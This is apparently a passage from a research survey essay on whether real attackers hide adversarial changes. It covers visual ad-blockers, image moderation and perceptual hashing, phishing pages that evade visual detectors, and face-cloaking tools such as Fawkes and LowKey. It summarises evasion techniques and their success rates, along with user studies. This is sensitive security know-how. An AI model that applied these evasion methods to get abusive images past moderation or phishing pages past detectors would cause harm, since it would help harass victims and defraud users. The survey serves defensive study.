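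Instead of perturbing pictures, publishers and ad networks have mainly changed page code, and users usually can't see those changes even when no one tries to hide them. The attack tool in *A4* (2020) evaded AdGraph, a blocker that applies machine learning to a page's code and network traffic, about 60% of the time without visibly altering the page. *WebGraph* (2021) notes that AdGraph is open to some of the same tricks as filter lists because it relies on features such as the length of a web address. Invisible code changes don't work against a blocker that looks only at the finished picture. If such blockers became common, ad networks would have more reason to perturb the pictures themselves, which is the kind of shift Raff and colleagues expected.

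Attackers could still make visible changes that users don't mind. Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, studied ads that a chatbot weaves into its answers, and simulated advertisers who change their style to avoid detection. Models small enough to run on a user's device handled the change badly, although larger ones that locate the advertised product or brand in the text were largely unaffected. A reader sees every word of a restyled ad but has no reason to find it suspicious. Advertisers might also avoid detection by making banners look less typical, as far as the disclosure rules allow.

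An attacker has fewer alternatives on radio than on the web. AdblockRadio is an open-source player that labels each four seconds of sound as speech, music or advertising, and turns down the volume or changes station when an ad begins. The broadcaster sends a single audio stream, so it has no page code to rewrite and cannot run a program on the listener's device to detect the blocker. Tramèr and colleagues added noise to the ads in the project's demonstration podcast, and the player no longer recognised any of them. The ads were 37 decibels louder than the noise, or about 5,000 times as powerful, and the researchers call the noise "near-inaudible". Every listener receives the same noise, including those who have never blocked an ad, so the broadcaster has good reason to keep it faint. But it could presumably accept a slight hiss, or have a presenter read out the ad in the programme's usual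 style.

### When one user's picture hides another user's post

Tramèr and colleagues also describe an attack by someone unconnected to advertising. Jerry uploads an altered picture to Facebook, and it appears next to a post by Tom. The blocker's object detector mistakes Tom's post for an ad and hides it from anyone who uses that blocker. This can happen because the detector uses the whole screenshot to place each box, so something in one part of the page can produce a box in another. Jerry cannot edit Tom's post, and Facebook would normally keep the two users' content separate, but the blocker is allowed to alter everything on the page.

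The researchers perturbed an existing picture, but Jerry could have chosen any picture. He might start with a busy pattern that hides the changes, or post something plainly strange. People who see it have no original to compare it with, and those whose blocker has hidden Tom's post have little reason to connect its absence with Jerry's picture. Jerry mainly has to avoid having his upload removed, so the attack requires at most a non-suspicious input. If Facebook tolerates odd-looking pictures, the input is close to unconstrained. The attack is troubling for anyone designing a visual ad-blocker, but it is not the kind of example Gilmer and colleagues were looking for.

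### Few blockers to attack

A visual ad blocker has to withstand both disguised ads and honeypots. Even a reliable test for tampering would not be enough, because the altered item might be an ad that the blocker should hide or a honeypot that it should leave alone. The blocker also has to classify items almost instantly on an ordinary computer. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that these blockers faced essentially the worst possible conditions for a visual classifier.

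Eyeo, which makes Adblock Plus and had promoted Sentinel, came to a similar view. *Project Moonshot* reports that the company tried to detect ads in screenshots but soon gave up. Eyeo found such systems easy to evade, and it mentions how much research aims to attack them. It also found that the models were too heavy to run in a browser in real time, and that the same pictures could appear in both ads and ordinary content. Its developers switched to analysing page code. The attacks may therefore have influenced a product without anyone using them on the public, but eyeo gave several other reasons, and it did not say that an attack had to be invisible to succeed.

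Visual ad-blocking remains marginal. In *Google’s Gemini blocked billions of bad ads. That’s good news*, AdGuard says that its experiments with AI, including a vision-based one, produced working prototypes that were far from finished products, and that AI is not ready to replace filter lists. The Chrome Web Store listing for *AI AdBlocker (Experimental)*, an extension that can apply vision models to images on a page, showed 159 users after an update in November 2025. uBlock Origin, a conventional blocker, had at least 14 million users in June 2026, according to EMARKETER's *Chrome’s ad-blocker phaseout gives advertisers more visibility* (2026), although Chrome was then ending support for its type of extension.

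The technical obstacles are getting smaller. In *XBIDetective* (2025), a general-purpose vision-language model identified ads in website screenshots with 86% accuracy without special training. TheGarageDev's *Minus-v0.1* is a smaller model that runs inside Chrome and classifies images from their pixels alone. Its developer reports that it caught 98% of the ads in a test of 999 web images, with 11 false alarms, but gives no results against adversarial examples. Anyone can download the model, so an ad network would have the access that Tramèr and colleagues describe.

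There appears to be no public report of a publisher or ad network using an adversarial perturbation against a visual ad-blocker. So few people use these blockers that an ad network would gain almost nothing by altering millions of ads to reach a few hundred people. The lack of reports is therefore weak evidence about whether the attack would work or whether attackers would bother to make it invisible.

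## Image moderation: do evaders hide their changes?

Few people use visual ad-blockers, but large social networks screen the pictures that people upload, and many people try to get banned ones through. Gilmer and colleagues described two such evaders in 2018. One is the pirate streaming the boxing match to viewers who tolerate obvious changes. Such attacks were already common, and some pirates filmed a television screen or hid a film inside a 360-degree video.

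The other evader posts compromising pictures of a real person to harass them. Each picture has to pass an automatic filter and still clearly show that person. Gilmer and colleagues call the people who see it neutral, because they neither help the attacker nor defend against the attack. In both cases the evader needs viewers to recognise the content, and whether they also notice the editing matters little.

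Calling the viewers "neutral" is a little too simple in the second case, since some will be the victim's friends, and any of them can report the picture. But they would report it for what it shows, so they would object just as much if the editing were invisible. The intruder at the checkpoint needed to pass as an ordinary visitor, whereas this evader needs people to recognise what makes the picture objectionable.

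### What advertisers did on two Chinese sites

The best evidence about real evaders comes from *Stealthy Porn* (Yuan, Tang and colleagues, 2019). Between March and August 2018, the team collected 4,042,698 pictures from Baidu Tieba, a Chinese forum site, and Sina Weibo, a microblogging service. Both sites ban explicit content. The team was looking for pornographic advertisements, usually for a sexual product or app, that someone had altered to get past detectors.

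Their search tool, Malèna, first discards any picture without text or a QR code, because advertisers have to show people where to go. It then finds each person in the picture and checks that region separately for explicit content. This works because advertisers usually leave some part fairly clear, since distorting everything would lose the viewer's interest. Malèna then runs the picture through four detectors, from Google, Baidu, Yahoo and the AI company Clarifai, and reports it only if at least one of them fails to flag it. On a test set of 500 pictures, half of them altered advertisements, 91% of its reports were correct and it found 85% of the advertisements.

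Malèna reported 4,353 pictures from the two sites, and 35.6% of them got past all four detectors. The best detector, Yahoo's, caught only 39.7%. The changes were plain to see. Almost half of the pictures had added noise, about a third had something covering part of the scene, and 816 combined at least three kinds of distortion.

Crude changes worked often enough to be worth using, but the 35.6% figure overstates how often altered advertisements got past all four detectors. Malèna left out any picture that all four caught. Mistaken reports also raise the figure, because harmless pictures usually pass every detector. If 9% of the reports were wrong, as in the test, and all of those pictures passed, the share of genuine advertisements that passed would be about 29%.

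The distortions also made the pictures less attractive, so an advertiser would presumably have preferred an invisible change that worked as well and took no more effort. The need to keep a picture appealing limits how much an advertiser can distort it, but that has nothing to do with secrecy, because potential customers don't need to believe that the picture is unedited.

### Could the search have missed subtle changes?

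Yuan and colleagues also looked for pictures with almost imperceptible changes, the kind of attack that most researchers study, that had passed all four detectors. They found none, even among pictures without advertising text. To check whether Malèna could find such pictures, they made 200 of their own with a well-known attack aimed at Yahoo's detector. All 200 got past Yahoo's detector, but Malèna caught 196, so subtle changes evidently did not hide pictures from the search.

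The test could miss subtle changes tailored to a single site's filter. The team computed all 200 changes against one detector, but during the inspection they counted a picture only if it had passed all four. A perturbation designed for one model often fails against others, so a picture could have got past the site's filter without meeting the team's criterion. If all four detectors caught it, Malèna would not have reported it at all.

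The 4,353 pictures also reflect far fewer separate decisions about how to evade a filter. When Yuan and colleagues linked pictures that shared explicit content or contact details, the three largest groups contained 2,458 pictures. In the largest group, 1,238 of the 1,325 pictures were variants of a single image. The finding therefore mostly describes a small number of advertising operations, and a more skilled one could have been working elsewhere.

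The two sites also don't represent the whole internet, because strict censorship in China gives advertisers an unusually strong reason to disguise explicit pictures. In a smaller check, the team found six altered advertisements among 80,000 pictures on Twitter, a rate about 14 times lower.

Even so, these attackers had money at stake and were already evading machine-learning models on sites with huge audiences. Gilmer and colleagues had to imagine how such attackers would behave, but Yuan and colleagues could observe them, and concluded that they were probably using a fixed set of editing tricks instead of computing perturbations.

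### Old edits against newer detectors

Moderation models have changed a great deal since 2018, and better ones might have forced evaders to be more subtle. In *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested eight image classifiers, including three built on general vision-language models, on about 10,000 labelled pictures. They used the F1 score, which penalises both missed unsafe pictures and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect classifier. The average was close to 0.8 for sexual and shocking pictures but below 0.6 for hate, harassment and self-harm.

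GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced, performed best overall but still missed 14.4% of hateful pictures that nobody had altered to fool it. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "content troll" who wants to get *any* objectionable picture onto a service. The troll can choose which picture to start from, so may not need to perturb anything. If the misses were independent, a troll who tried five different unaltered hateful pictures would have about a 54% chance of getting at least one past the model.

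Someone who has to post a particular picture can still use ordinary editing. In *Old Tricks, New Models*, Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026) tested seven simple edits that required no knowledge of the models, sending about 600,000 queries to commercial moderation services from OpenAI, Amazon and Google. They counted how often a service accepted an edited picture after flagging the original. On pornographic pictures, the edits with no adjustable strength succeeded between 1% and 44% of the time, depending on the edit and the service.

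The other edits could be made stronger or weaker, so Alecci and colleagues set a minimum structural similarity to the original, using a version of SSIM that compares pictures at several scales. With the minimum at 0.6, the most effective edit got 30% to 46% of flagged pictures accepted, depending on the service. Changes of that size are usually easy to see. The researchers describe the edited pictures as still recognisable, but they don't report testing this with people.

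Their audit shows what would work against these services, but it doesn't measure what evaders do. A platform may have other checks behind the service it pays for. Even so, the audit suggests that crude changes still work despite better models.

### Matching pictures that a platform already knows

Platforms can use a classifier to assess new pictures. Once a platform has identified a picture as banned, it can instead look for copies, usually with a perceptual hash, a short code designed so that similar-looking pictures get similar codes. With a cryptographic hash, even a tiny change to the file produces an unrelated code.

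Hao, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *It’s Not What It Looks Like*, describe how a typical perceptual hash works. The program first simplifies the picture, for example by smoothing it or removing the colour. It then measures a small number of broad features and rounds the measurements to a string of bits. To compare an upload q with a known picture r, the platform calculates

d(r, q) = (number of bits that differ) / (length of the code),

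and declares a match if d is no greater than a threshold τ. For pHash, a widely used method with a 64-bit code, Hao and colleagues set τ at 0.2, so two pictures can differ in up to 12 bits and still match.

An evader tries to push d above τ while keeping the content of the picture. Someone who wants a false match tries to bring d down to τ or below for a picture that shows something else. Raising τ makes evasion harder but false matches more common, so a platform cannot solve evasion simply by accepting looser matches. With a pHash threshold of 0.47, a typical search of a database of about 1.28 million pictures would return around 100,000 wrong ones.

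Hao and colleagues built an attack that searches for a way to change a picture's hash a lot while keeping LPIPS, the perceptual distance based on a neural network, small. They assumed that the attacker could obtain the hash of any picture but did not know how the program computed it. On a sample of ordinary photographs, they changed the hash by about 20 bits with an average LPIPS of only 0.034, and searches no longer returned the original for any of them.

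The attack was less reliable against a system the attacker could not query. Changes computed for pHash hid the original in only 32% of searches when the database used a different hash, Blockhash. More elaborate versions transferred better but altered the pictures more. Hao and colleagues also tried their attack on reverse image search engines, which find copies of a picture online. It removed all relevant results from the first page every time on TinEye and Bing, and 64% of the time on Google.

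Newer hashes, which use neural networks, can still be evaded. Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026) attacked eight of them in *Double Down on Defense*. An attacker with full knowledge of the hash evaded a match 98.6% of the time on average, and one without full knowledge did so 20.6% of the time. Common edits such as compression, cropping and rotation evaded each hash less than 1% of the time.

Developers design perceptual hashes to survive common edits, so an evader who wants to repost a known picture may need a computed perturbation. This is close to the opposite of what happened with classifiers, and it is the best reason in image moderation for defenders to study such attacks. The perturbation still doesn't have to be invisible, because an evader can make it larger if viewers will tolerate the result.

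Sun and colleagues show how a defence could push evaders in that direction. Their method compares many slightly noisy copies of the two pictures, and also alters the reference picture before publication so that later copies are easier to match. Together these steps reduced the fully informed attacker's success rate from 98.6% to 11.8%. The reduced rate is 13.5% without one of the eight hashes, which is useless in practice because it matched every pair of unrelated pictures.

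Against this defence, the attack succeeded 0.09% of the time with the smallest perturbation budget and 30.8% of the time with the largest, which visibly damaged the picture. An advertiser who already covers pictures in noise might well accept that damage. The defence also made one hash more vulnerable to ordinary edits, which evaded it 23.6% of the time, up from 0.5%.

Altering the reference before publication is also impractical for abusive pictures, because the abuser often publishes them first. Without that step, the informed attacker still succeeded 43.8% of the time. When the owner does publish first, the alteration may be a nuisance. Sun and colleagues found visible differences in texture for two of the hashes, although they call the alteration imperceptible.

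### Reviewers, reports and accounts worth keeping

So far the only obstacle has been a machine. A better case for hiding the change needs people who can remove the picture, and most platforms have some. Suppose that human moderators check a random fraction r of uploads and remove anything they recognise as banned. Let u be the rate at which unseen changes evade the model, and v the rate for visible ones. If the picture shows something plainly forbidden, the moderator will remove it whether or not the editing is visible. The two routes then succeed with probability

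u × (1 − r) and v × (1 − r).

Moderation reduces the success rates of unseen and visible changes by the same proportion, so it gives the evader no reason to prefer an unseen one. Using the earlier invented success rates of 40% for the unseen change and 90% for the visible one, if moderators check one upload in ten, the rates fall to 36% and 81%. The evader might prefer some visible distortion if it makes the picture harder for a moderator to judge in a few seconds.

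Much the same applies to users who report posts. They far outnumber moderators, but they too can see what is in the picture. Their reports may also come too late. An abusive picture can humiliate its victim within an hour, and an advertisement needs to stay up only until somebody scans the code. Yuan and colleagues' crawler kept revisiting the newest forum posts to collect pictures before users reported them and the site deleted them. Advertisers responded to removals by posting again, and one picture appeared 4,171 times from 251 accounts.

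Evaders may have more reason to hide their changes when people cannot tell from the picture alone that it breaks the rules. Hao and colleagues give the example of a photograph of Stacey Abrams, then a candidate for governor of Georgia, with the activist Linda Sarsour. Somebody added the word "Communist" to the campaign sign and posted the result on Facebook, where it spread widely. A reverse image search could find the genuine photograph and expose the edit. After Hao and colleagues perturbed the doctored version, the genuine photograph no longer appeared among the top results.

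People who spread such a picture want to deceive viewers, as do fraudsters who use a stranger's portrait on a dating site, and odd speckling might make those viewers suspicious. These are the best examples of evaders with a reason to hide their changes, but their viewers have not normally seen the original, so the perturbed picture only has to be non-suspicious. Even a badly cropped or compressed photograph will pass as an ordinary one from the web.

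Some observers, such as a photographer looking for stolen work, do have the original and can compare the two versions. This doesn't give the thief a reason to hide the change, because a copy that looks identical to the original is the most obvious theft. An imperceptible change helps the thief only by preserving the picture's quality.

The value of the evader's account could matter more. Suppose again that only visible edits would give the evader away, with the same invented success rates. If being caught means losing an account worth ten successes, the visible change is the better choice only while observers notice it less than about 5% of the time. In the earlier example, where the loss equaled only one success, the threshold was about 26%. A shop that sells through one well-established account and uses copied product photographs therefore has good reason to avoid conspicuous edits. It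 could also take its own photographs and have no need for evasion.

The advertisers in the field study behaved as if they could easily replace their accounts. By the end of August 2018, Baidu had banned or deleted 2,748 of the 3,080 Tieba accounts that had posted altered advertisements. Weibo was slower, and 399 of 472 accounts there were still active. Yuan and colleagues judged that criminals had taken over 377 of the surviving accounts on the two sites from ordinary users. The largest campaign used 1,314 accounts to distribute its 1,325 pictures. An advertiser who steals accounts loses little when the platform closes one, and so has little reason to make subtler changes to protect them.

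### A harmless picture that matches a banned one

Unlike an evader, an attacker who seeks a false match wants the system to react. In the research that Hao and colleagues review, some attackers altered a photograph by changing a car's number plate or adding a small flag, without changing the photograph's hash. This could fool a system that uses the hash to check for tampering. The change has to be visible, because the attacker wants people to believe the new detail.

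A more worrying attack is to send a victim a harmless-looking picture that matches a banned one. A plan that Apple announced in August 2021 suggested this attack. Apple would check photographs on their way to its iCloud storage against hashes of known child abuse images, using a neural network called NeuralHash. Later that month, developers extracted the network and published pairs of completely different pictures with the same hash. Deliberate collisions were already known, and *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026) cites a 2020 paper on them.

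Accidental matches seem to be rare. Sun and colleagues found that NeuralHash matched none of the unrelated image pairs they tested. This offers little reassurance about deliberate matches, which their study did not examine.

The victim is the first person who could notice the attack, and noticing would probably defeat it. Someone who receives a square of grey static may delete it or never save it. Sending a real banned picture would be much worse for the attacker, who would have to obtain illegal material and send it to a person likely to be horrified by it. Going unnoticed is therefore close to essential, more so than in any other attack on image moderation.

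But the attacker can start from almost any picture, because only the target hash is fixed. The victim has no earlier version to compare it with, so a pleasant landscape with slightly odd colours would work. The case therefore does not meet the 2018 definition, for the same reason that the intruder's disguise does not.

The attack comes closer to meeting the definition if the attacker alters photographs that the victim already owns. For instance, a malicious photo-editing app could add perturbations to family pictures as it saved them. The app cannot choose the pictures, and the owner knows what they should look like. This attack is hypothetical, and an app with that much access might have easier ways to cause trouble. Every collision would also have to work without visible damage, which is much harder than finding one suitable picture.

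A human reviewer would be a further obstacle to any planted match. Apple planned to have a person check an account's matches once they reached a set number, before making any report. A reviewer who sees a dog or a birthday party will dismiss the match, so a false accusation would require pictures that look innocent to the victim and criminal to the reviewer. The attack is more likely to work if the attacker only wants to waste reviewers' time, or if a platform locks accounts automatically and has a person look at the pictures only on appeal.

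## Phishing pages: does a visible change warn the victim?

People who look at a banned picture rarely care whether somebody has edited it, but a phishing page has to deceive the people who see it. It imitates the website of a bank, a delivery company or an email service so that visitors will type in a password or a card number. Even if the page gets past an automatic detector, a visitor can close it at the first doubt. A suspicious visitor may also report the address, and browsers may then block it for everybody else. So a change that fools the detector could still lose the attacker a victim if the visitor notices it.

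Many recent detectors rely on visual similarity. They take a screenshot and compare the logo, or the whole page, with a reference list of well-known brands. If they find a match, they check whether the address belongs to that brand. A page that looks like PayPal's at an address PayPal doesn't own is almost certainly a fake, so a perfect copy is the easiest page to catch. The phisher therefore needs a page that people will mistake for PayPal's but that the detector won't match to PayPal.

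The phisher builds the page and can choose which brand to imitate, so the fake counts as a non-suspicious input in the 2018 scheme. Victims don't have the real page open for comparison, but regular customers might be expected to remember what it looks like.

### What phishers change

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues asked whether criminals use the kind of calculation that produced the panda. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples. They also obtained data from a security company whose phishing detector uses deep learning. In July 2022, about 9,000 phishing pages scored so close to the detector's threshold that experts had to check them by hand.

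The vast majority of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. Apruzzese and colleagues put most of the failures down to "natural" changes that the developers could not have predicted. From the rest, they studied a small set in detail and released screenshots of 100 evasive pages. Two researchers tried to work out how each page had evaded the detector, and often listed more than one trick. The company's name appeared in an unusual style on 25 pages, 23 had a blurry logo and 20 used cropping. Some left out the name (16) or the logo (13), used a different logo (12), stretched it (11) or added a background pattern (8).

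A visitor could see every one of these changes, and phishers have known such tricks for decades. But nobody can tell from a screenshot whether a blurry logo was a deliberate evasion or careless work. Inspecting pages by eye also favours visible tricks, because a researcher will not find a perturbation too faint to see. Apruzzese and colleagues accept this limit, and answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)". *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites their search for its lack of evidence of such attacks in network intrusion.

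A 2021 contest suggests why a phisher might not use mathematical methods. Teams had to get phishing pages past a detector whose workings they could not see, using as few queries as possible. The teams that came first and third relied only on their expertise in phishing. The winners needed 320 queries but were the last to submit a solution. A criminal may well prefer the quicker method of the third-placed team, which needed 608 queries but submitted first.

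Ji, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, used a far larger collection of phishing pages. Its 451,514 pages imitated 270 brands and came from addresses reported to an industry clearing house between July 2021 and July 2023. They retrained six detectors on the same list of brands and ran them on the whole collection. PhishIntention, which compares logos and also looks for a login form, caught 53% of the pages and raised no false alarms on 2,500 snapshots of legitimate sites. Phishpedia, which compares only logos, caught 70% but flagged 16% of the legitimate snapshots.

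The team then examined 6,000 failures by hand and identified 13 kinds of visible manipulation. Some phishers removed the logo or changed its colour, and one fake Facebook page wrote the company's name in capitals. Others left out the login form that PhishIntention expects. But many pages escaped detection without any manipulation. When the researchers added more versions of each brand's logo to the reference list, Phishpedia's detection rate on the brands it knew rose from 74% to 88%. Ji and colleagues suggest that people will easily overlook an altered logo, but they did not test this. Their collection contains only pages that somebody reported, so it may lack some of the most convincing fakes.

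### A test with 470 people

In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) tested whether visible changes warn victims. They recruited 470 people in the United States and split them into two equal groups. Each person saw screenshots of 15 pages, each for a different well-known brand, and rated every page from "definitely phishing" to "definitely legitimate". The researchers explained what phishing was and told participants that their task was to detect it.

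Each group saw seven legitimate pages and eight phishing pages. The first group's phishing pages came unaltered from an existing collection. The second group saw four that the researchers had altered in the laboratory and four from the 100 evasive pages that Apruzzese and colleagues had released.

For the laboratory pages, the team trained a detector that reads a page's code. It caught 98% of ordinary phishing pages and wrongly flagged 4% of legitimate ones. The team then altered phishing pages by scattering typos through the text, replacing the background with a picture, adding a row of small images at the foot of the page, or filling in the password box with a readable "123456". They kept only the pages that got past the detector.

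| Phishing page | People who recognised it | Odds of recognition relative to unaltered pages |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 51% | 1 |
| Typos | 85% | 5.6 |
| New background | 50–56% | 0.9 |
| Images at the foot | 50–56% | 1.1 |
| Readable password | 50–56% | 1.2 |
| Evasive page from the wild | 63% | 1.6 |

The odds come from the study's statistical model, which accounts for differences between participants and how well they knew each brand. Only the typos and the pages from the wild differed reliably from the unaltered pages. The other three changes got past the detector without making people measurably more suspicious.

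### Small changes that people notice

People rarely mentioned the new background, although it changed far more of the screen than the typos did. Of the 89 comments analysed on pages with a new background, three mentioned it and another 43 came from people who had recognised the page as phishing for some other reason. On pages with typos, 69 of 93 comments mentioned the spelling. Across all the pages that the second group took for phishing, 38% of the comments mentioned the text and 9% mentioned images.

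Here too, the size of a change does not determine how noticeable it is. A few wrong letters undermined the deception far more than a whole new background. Telling participants to look for phishing may have exaggerated the effect of the typos, since spelling mistakes are a well-known warning sign, but it cannot easily explain why so few of them mentioned the background.

The position of a change may also matter. People recognised 58% of the pages with added images when the whole page fitted on the screen, but only 27% when they would have had to scroll down to see the images. Only two brands had pages that long, however, so the gap may reflect something else about those pages.

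People who visited a brand's site at least sometimes had about 16% lower odds of judging its pages correctly than people who rarely or never did. One participant, who had been checking a Wells Fargo account just before the study, saw a fake Wells Fargo page with the password in plain sight and wrote, "I can assure you this is legitimately legit". Yuan, Hao and colleagues suspect overconfidence. Whatever the cause, a regular customer's memory of a page seems to be a poor substitute for having the original to compare.

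### The price of evasion

The results also make it possible to estimate what visible evasion costs a phisher. Unaltered pages deceived 49% of viewers and evasive pages from the wild deceived 37%. Let a be the share of unaltered pages that get past the detector and e the share of altered ones. Altering the page brings in more victims when

0.37 × e > 0.49 × a, that is, when e/a > 0.49/0.37, or about 1.3.

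Visibly changed pages fail to deceive about a quarter of the people whom an unaltered page would have deceived, so evasion helps the attacker if it gets at least 1.3 times as many pages through. This is the earlier probability threshold with measured numbers for the observer.

Against a strong detector, altering a page can help the attacker even if the change makes some viewers suspicious. If the detector stops 98% of unaltered pages, an evasive page like those found in the wild needs to get through only 2.6% of the time to deceive as many people as an unaltered one. Pages with typos deceive only 15% of viewers, but even they would be worthwhile if they got through more than 6.5% of the time. Against a detector that stops half of unaltered pages, the evasive page would have to get through 66% of the time, and typos would not be worthwhile even if every page containing them got through.

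A phisher who could evade the detector invisibly would keep the full 49%. If visible changes get through 90% of the time, an invisible change is better if it gets through more than about 68% of the time. The need for stealth can therefore limit a phisher, but it does not rule out visible changes. It may not matter at all to a phisher who changes the background, because that change did not measurably lower the 49%.

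Some phishers can also avoid the choice by changing only the page's code. As with ad-blockers, however, this fails against detectors that analyze an image of the rendered page.

The figure of 1.3 is rough. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 1.2 to 1.5, if we treat every answer as independent. The figure also compares separate groups, although both did about equally well on legitimate pages (86% and 88%). The evasive pages from the wild covered only eight of the 15 brands, so some of the difference may come from the choice of brands.

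More importantly, those pages may have looked suspicious for reasons unrelated to evasion. Of the comments about them, 22% mentioned the text, 18% the layout and 9% the logo, even though changes to the company's name or logo were among the most common evasive tricks. A careless phisher may blur the logo and also write bad English. If so, part of the 12-point loss comes from careless work, and a skilled phisher could evade the detector with a smaller loss.

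The study also did not reproduce how people normally encounter phishing pages. Participants were on their guard, saw only desktop screenshots and could not check the address or click on anything. Yuan, Hao and colleagues regard their results as an upper limit on how well people detect phishing. Unprepared people would presumably fall for both unaltered and evasive pages more often, but the share of victims an attacker loses by altering a page depends on the ratio between the two rates. If unaltered pages deceived 90% of people and evasive ones 85%, for example, evasion would deceive more people overall once it got 6% more pages past the detector.

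### People who did not expect phishing

To avoid warning participants about phishing, Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, advertised their study on social media as a survey about website content. The 126 participants saw two legitimate pages and 18 phishing pages that had evaded a visual-similarity detector at a security company. They rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that each page belonged to a popular brand.

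The phishing pages scored about 4 on average. The first page, a close copy of Instagram's login page, scored about 4.8. A fake Netflix page with a squashed logo still scored about 4.5, although several people later said the logo looked wrong. Noticing the distortion was evidently not enough to make most people reject the page. The average fell to about 3 only near the end, with a Netflix page that barely resembled the real one.

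These ratings probably overstate how many people the pages would deceive. Someone might agree that a page is "of a popular brand" just because it carries the brand's name. Draganovic and colleagues chose the 18 pages from hundreds, most of which they considered poorly made, and always showed the most convincing ones first. They also included no unaltered phishing pages, so the study can't measure how many victims a phisher loses by altering a page to evade detection. It is still some evidence that visible flaws lose a phisher fewer victims when people aren't looking for them.

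It also found that people who knew a brand trusted its fake pages slightly more than people who didn't (an average of 4.14 against 3.96). This agrees with the American study but supports it only weakly, because the two averages cover different mixes of pages. More than half of the ratings from people who did not know the brand were for just two brands, Uber and Yahoo.

In a later experiment, described in *I can't recognize (yet)*, Yuan, Rado and colleagues showed 247 people phishing pages altered so that some elements appeared late. Participants trusted 70% of the altered pages. They generally noticed a difference only when the elements took more than three seconds to load fully, and slow pages are common on the web.

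## Face cloaks: whom must the change escape?

Unlike a phisher, someone who posts holiday photographs doesn't need to deceive viewers, but may want to stop face-recognition firms from learning their face. By early 2020, Clearview AI had reportedly collected more than three billion photographs from the web and used them to build a system that names people in new pictures. A face cloak is a perturbation that people add to their photographs before posting them, so that a firm that collects the photographs learns a false version of the face.

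The attackers described so far mostly altered the input a model had to classify. Someone who cloaks their photos can't do that, because the picture the model will classify comes from a security camera or a stranger's phone. They instead alter the examples the model is trained on, a technique researchers call data poisoning.

Face cloaks look like a promising answer to the 2018 claim. Someone who wants to share a picture of a particular wedding can't swap it for another picture, and can compare the cloaked copy with the original on the same phone. It is less clear whether the change has to be undetectable and, if so, to whom.

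### How Fawkes changes what a model learns

The best-known cloaking tool comes from the University of Chicago, where Shan, Wenger and colleagues described it in *Fawkes* (2020). It relies on a feature extractor, Φ, a neural network that turns a photograph of a face into a list of numbers. Photographs of the same person give similar lists, so a recognition system can identify a new face by finding the known faces closest to it. Fawkes works in three steps:

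1. *Choose a target.* The program takes a random selection of people from a public dataset and computes the average features, C_k, of each. It picks the person least like the owner, T = argmax_k min_x Dist(Φ(x), C_k), where x runs over the owner's photographs. In the paper's illustration, the target for the actress Gwyneth Paltrow is the actor Patrick Dempsey.
2. *Compute a cloak for each photograph.* The program pairs the photograph x with a random photograph of the target, x_T, and looks for the cloak δ that solves: minimise Dist(Φ(x_T), Φ(x ⊕ δ)) subject to |δ| < ρ. Here x ⊕ δ is the cloaked photograph, |δ| is its DSSIM distance from the original, and ρ is the budget, set at 0.007.
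3. *Keep other photographs away.* The owner posts only cloaked photographs and removes name tags from uncloaked ones that friends have posted.

A firm that trains on the cloaked photographs links the owner's name to features close to the target's. When a camera later captures the owner's real face, the features of that face lie away from those linked to the owner's name, and the model returns the name of whoever has the nearest features. This works even if the target isn't in the firm's database.

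Shan and colleagues measured protection as the share of ordinary photographs of the owner that the firm's model got wrong. Protection reached 100% at budgets above 0.005 when the owner and the firm used the same feature extractor, but it was lower when their extractors differed. Computing the cloaks with an extractor trained to resist small perturbations brought protection back to at least 95%. The team also uploaded 50 cloaked photographs of one of its members to commercial services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++, and tested each service with 32 ordinary photographs. The improved cloaks gave 100% protection against all three services, while the original version gave 100% against Microsoft, 34% against Amazon and none against Face++.

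Those were small tests of a single person. Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021) ran a harder test in *LowKey*, using photographs of 530 celebrities, 100 of whom had protection. Amazon's service still identified 77.5% of new photographs of people protected by Fawkes, compared with 93.7% without protection. Fawkes made almost no difference when the correct name only had to be among the 50 closest matches, which might be enough for police compiling a list of suspects (94.9% with Fawkes, 95.4% without).

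Their own tool, LowKey, cut Amazon's rate to 0.6% for the top match and 2.4% for the top 50. It has no target person. It simply pushes the photograph's features as far as it can from where they started, in four recognition networks at once, and it includes in the calculation the steps by which a real system finds and straightens a face. In outline, it looks for the altered photograph x′ that maximises

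D(x, x′) − α × LPIPS(x, x′),

where D is the average distance between the features of the two versions and α, normally 0.05, sets the price of visible change. LowKey therefore has no fixed budget, and some photographs come out looking worse than others.

### The owner, the friends and the firm

The owner and the owner's friends have to find the picture acceptable, but they don't have to be unaware of the change. Shan and colleagues require cloaks to be "imperceptible and not impact normal use of the image", but a change can be noticeable without affecting normal use. Friends usually see only the posted version, so they would accept slightly unusual colours. The owner can compare it with the original, but already knows about the change, having made it. The owner could even write under the picture that it has a cloak, and the friends would enjoy it just as much.

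The firm is the only party with a reason to object, and a firm that collects billions of photographs will not look at each one. Shan and colleagues give one argument for hiding the change from the firm, warning that openly corrupted pictures may alert it to the evasion and prompt stronger countermeasures. But the firm can use a program to find cloaked photographs.

*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) shows how easily cloaked photographs can be detected. The team trained a detector on cloaked and ordinary photographs of 25 people, then tested it on photographs of 20 others. It classified 99.8% of them correctly with Fawkes at its strongest setting and 99.1% at its weakest, so making the cloak fainter to human eyes made it little harder to detect. When Shan and colleagues considered how to avoid detection, their remedies changed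 where the photographs fell among the model's features and did not address what a person would see.

The owner may not lose much anyway if the firm detects the cloak. If the firm discards every cloaked photograph and has no others of the owner, it has nothing to learn the owner's face from. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues point to a more serious danger, that police might take an interest in people because they use cloaks. Making the cloak invisible to the human eye doesn't protect against that either.

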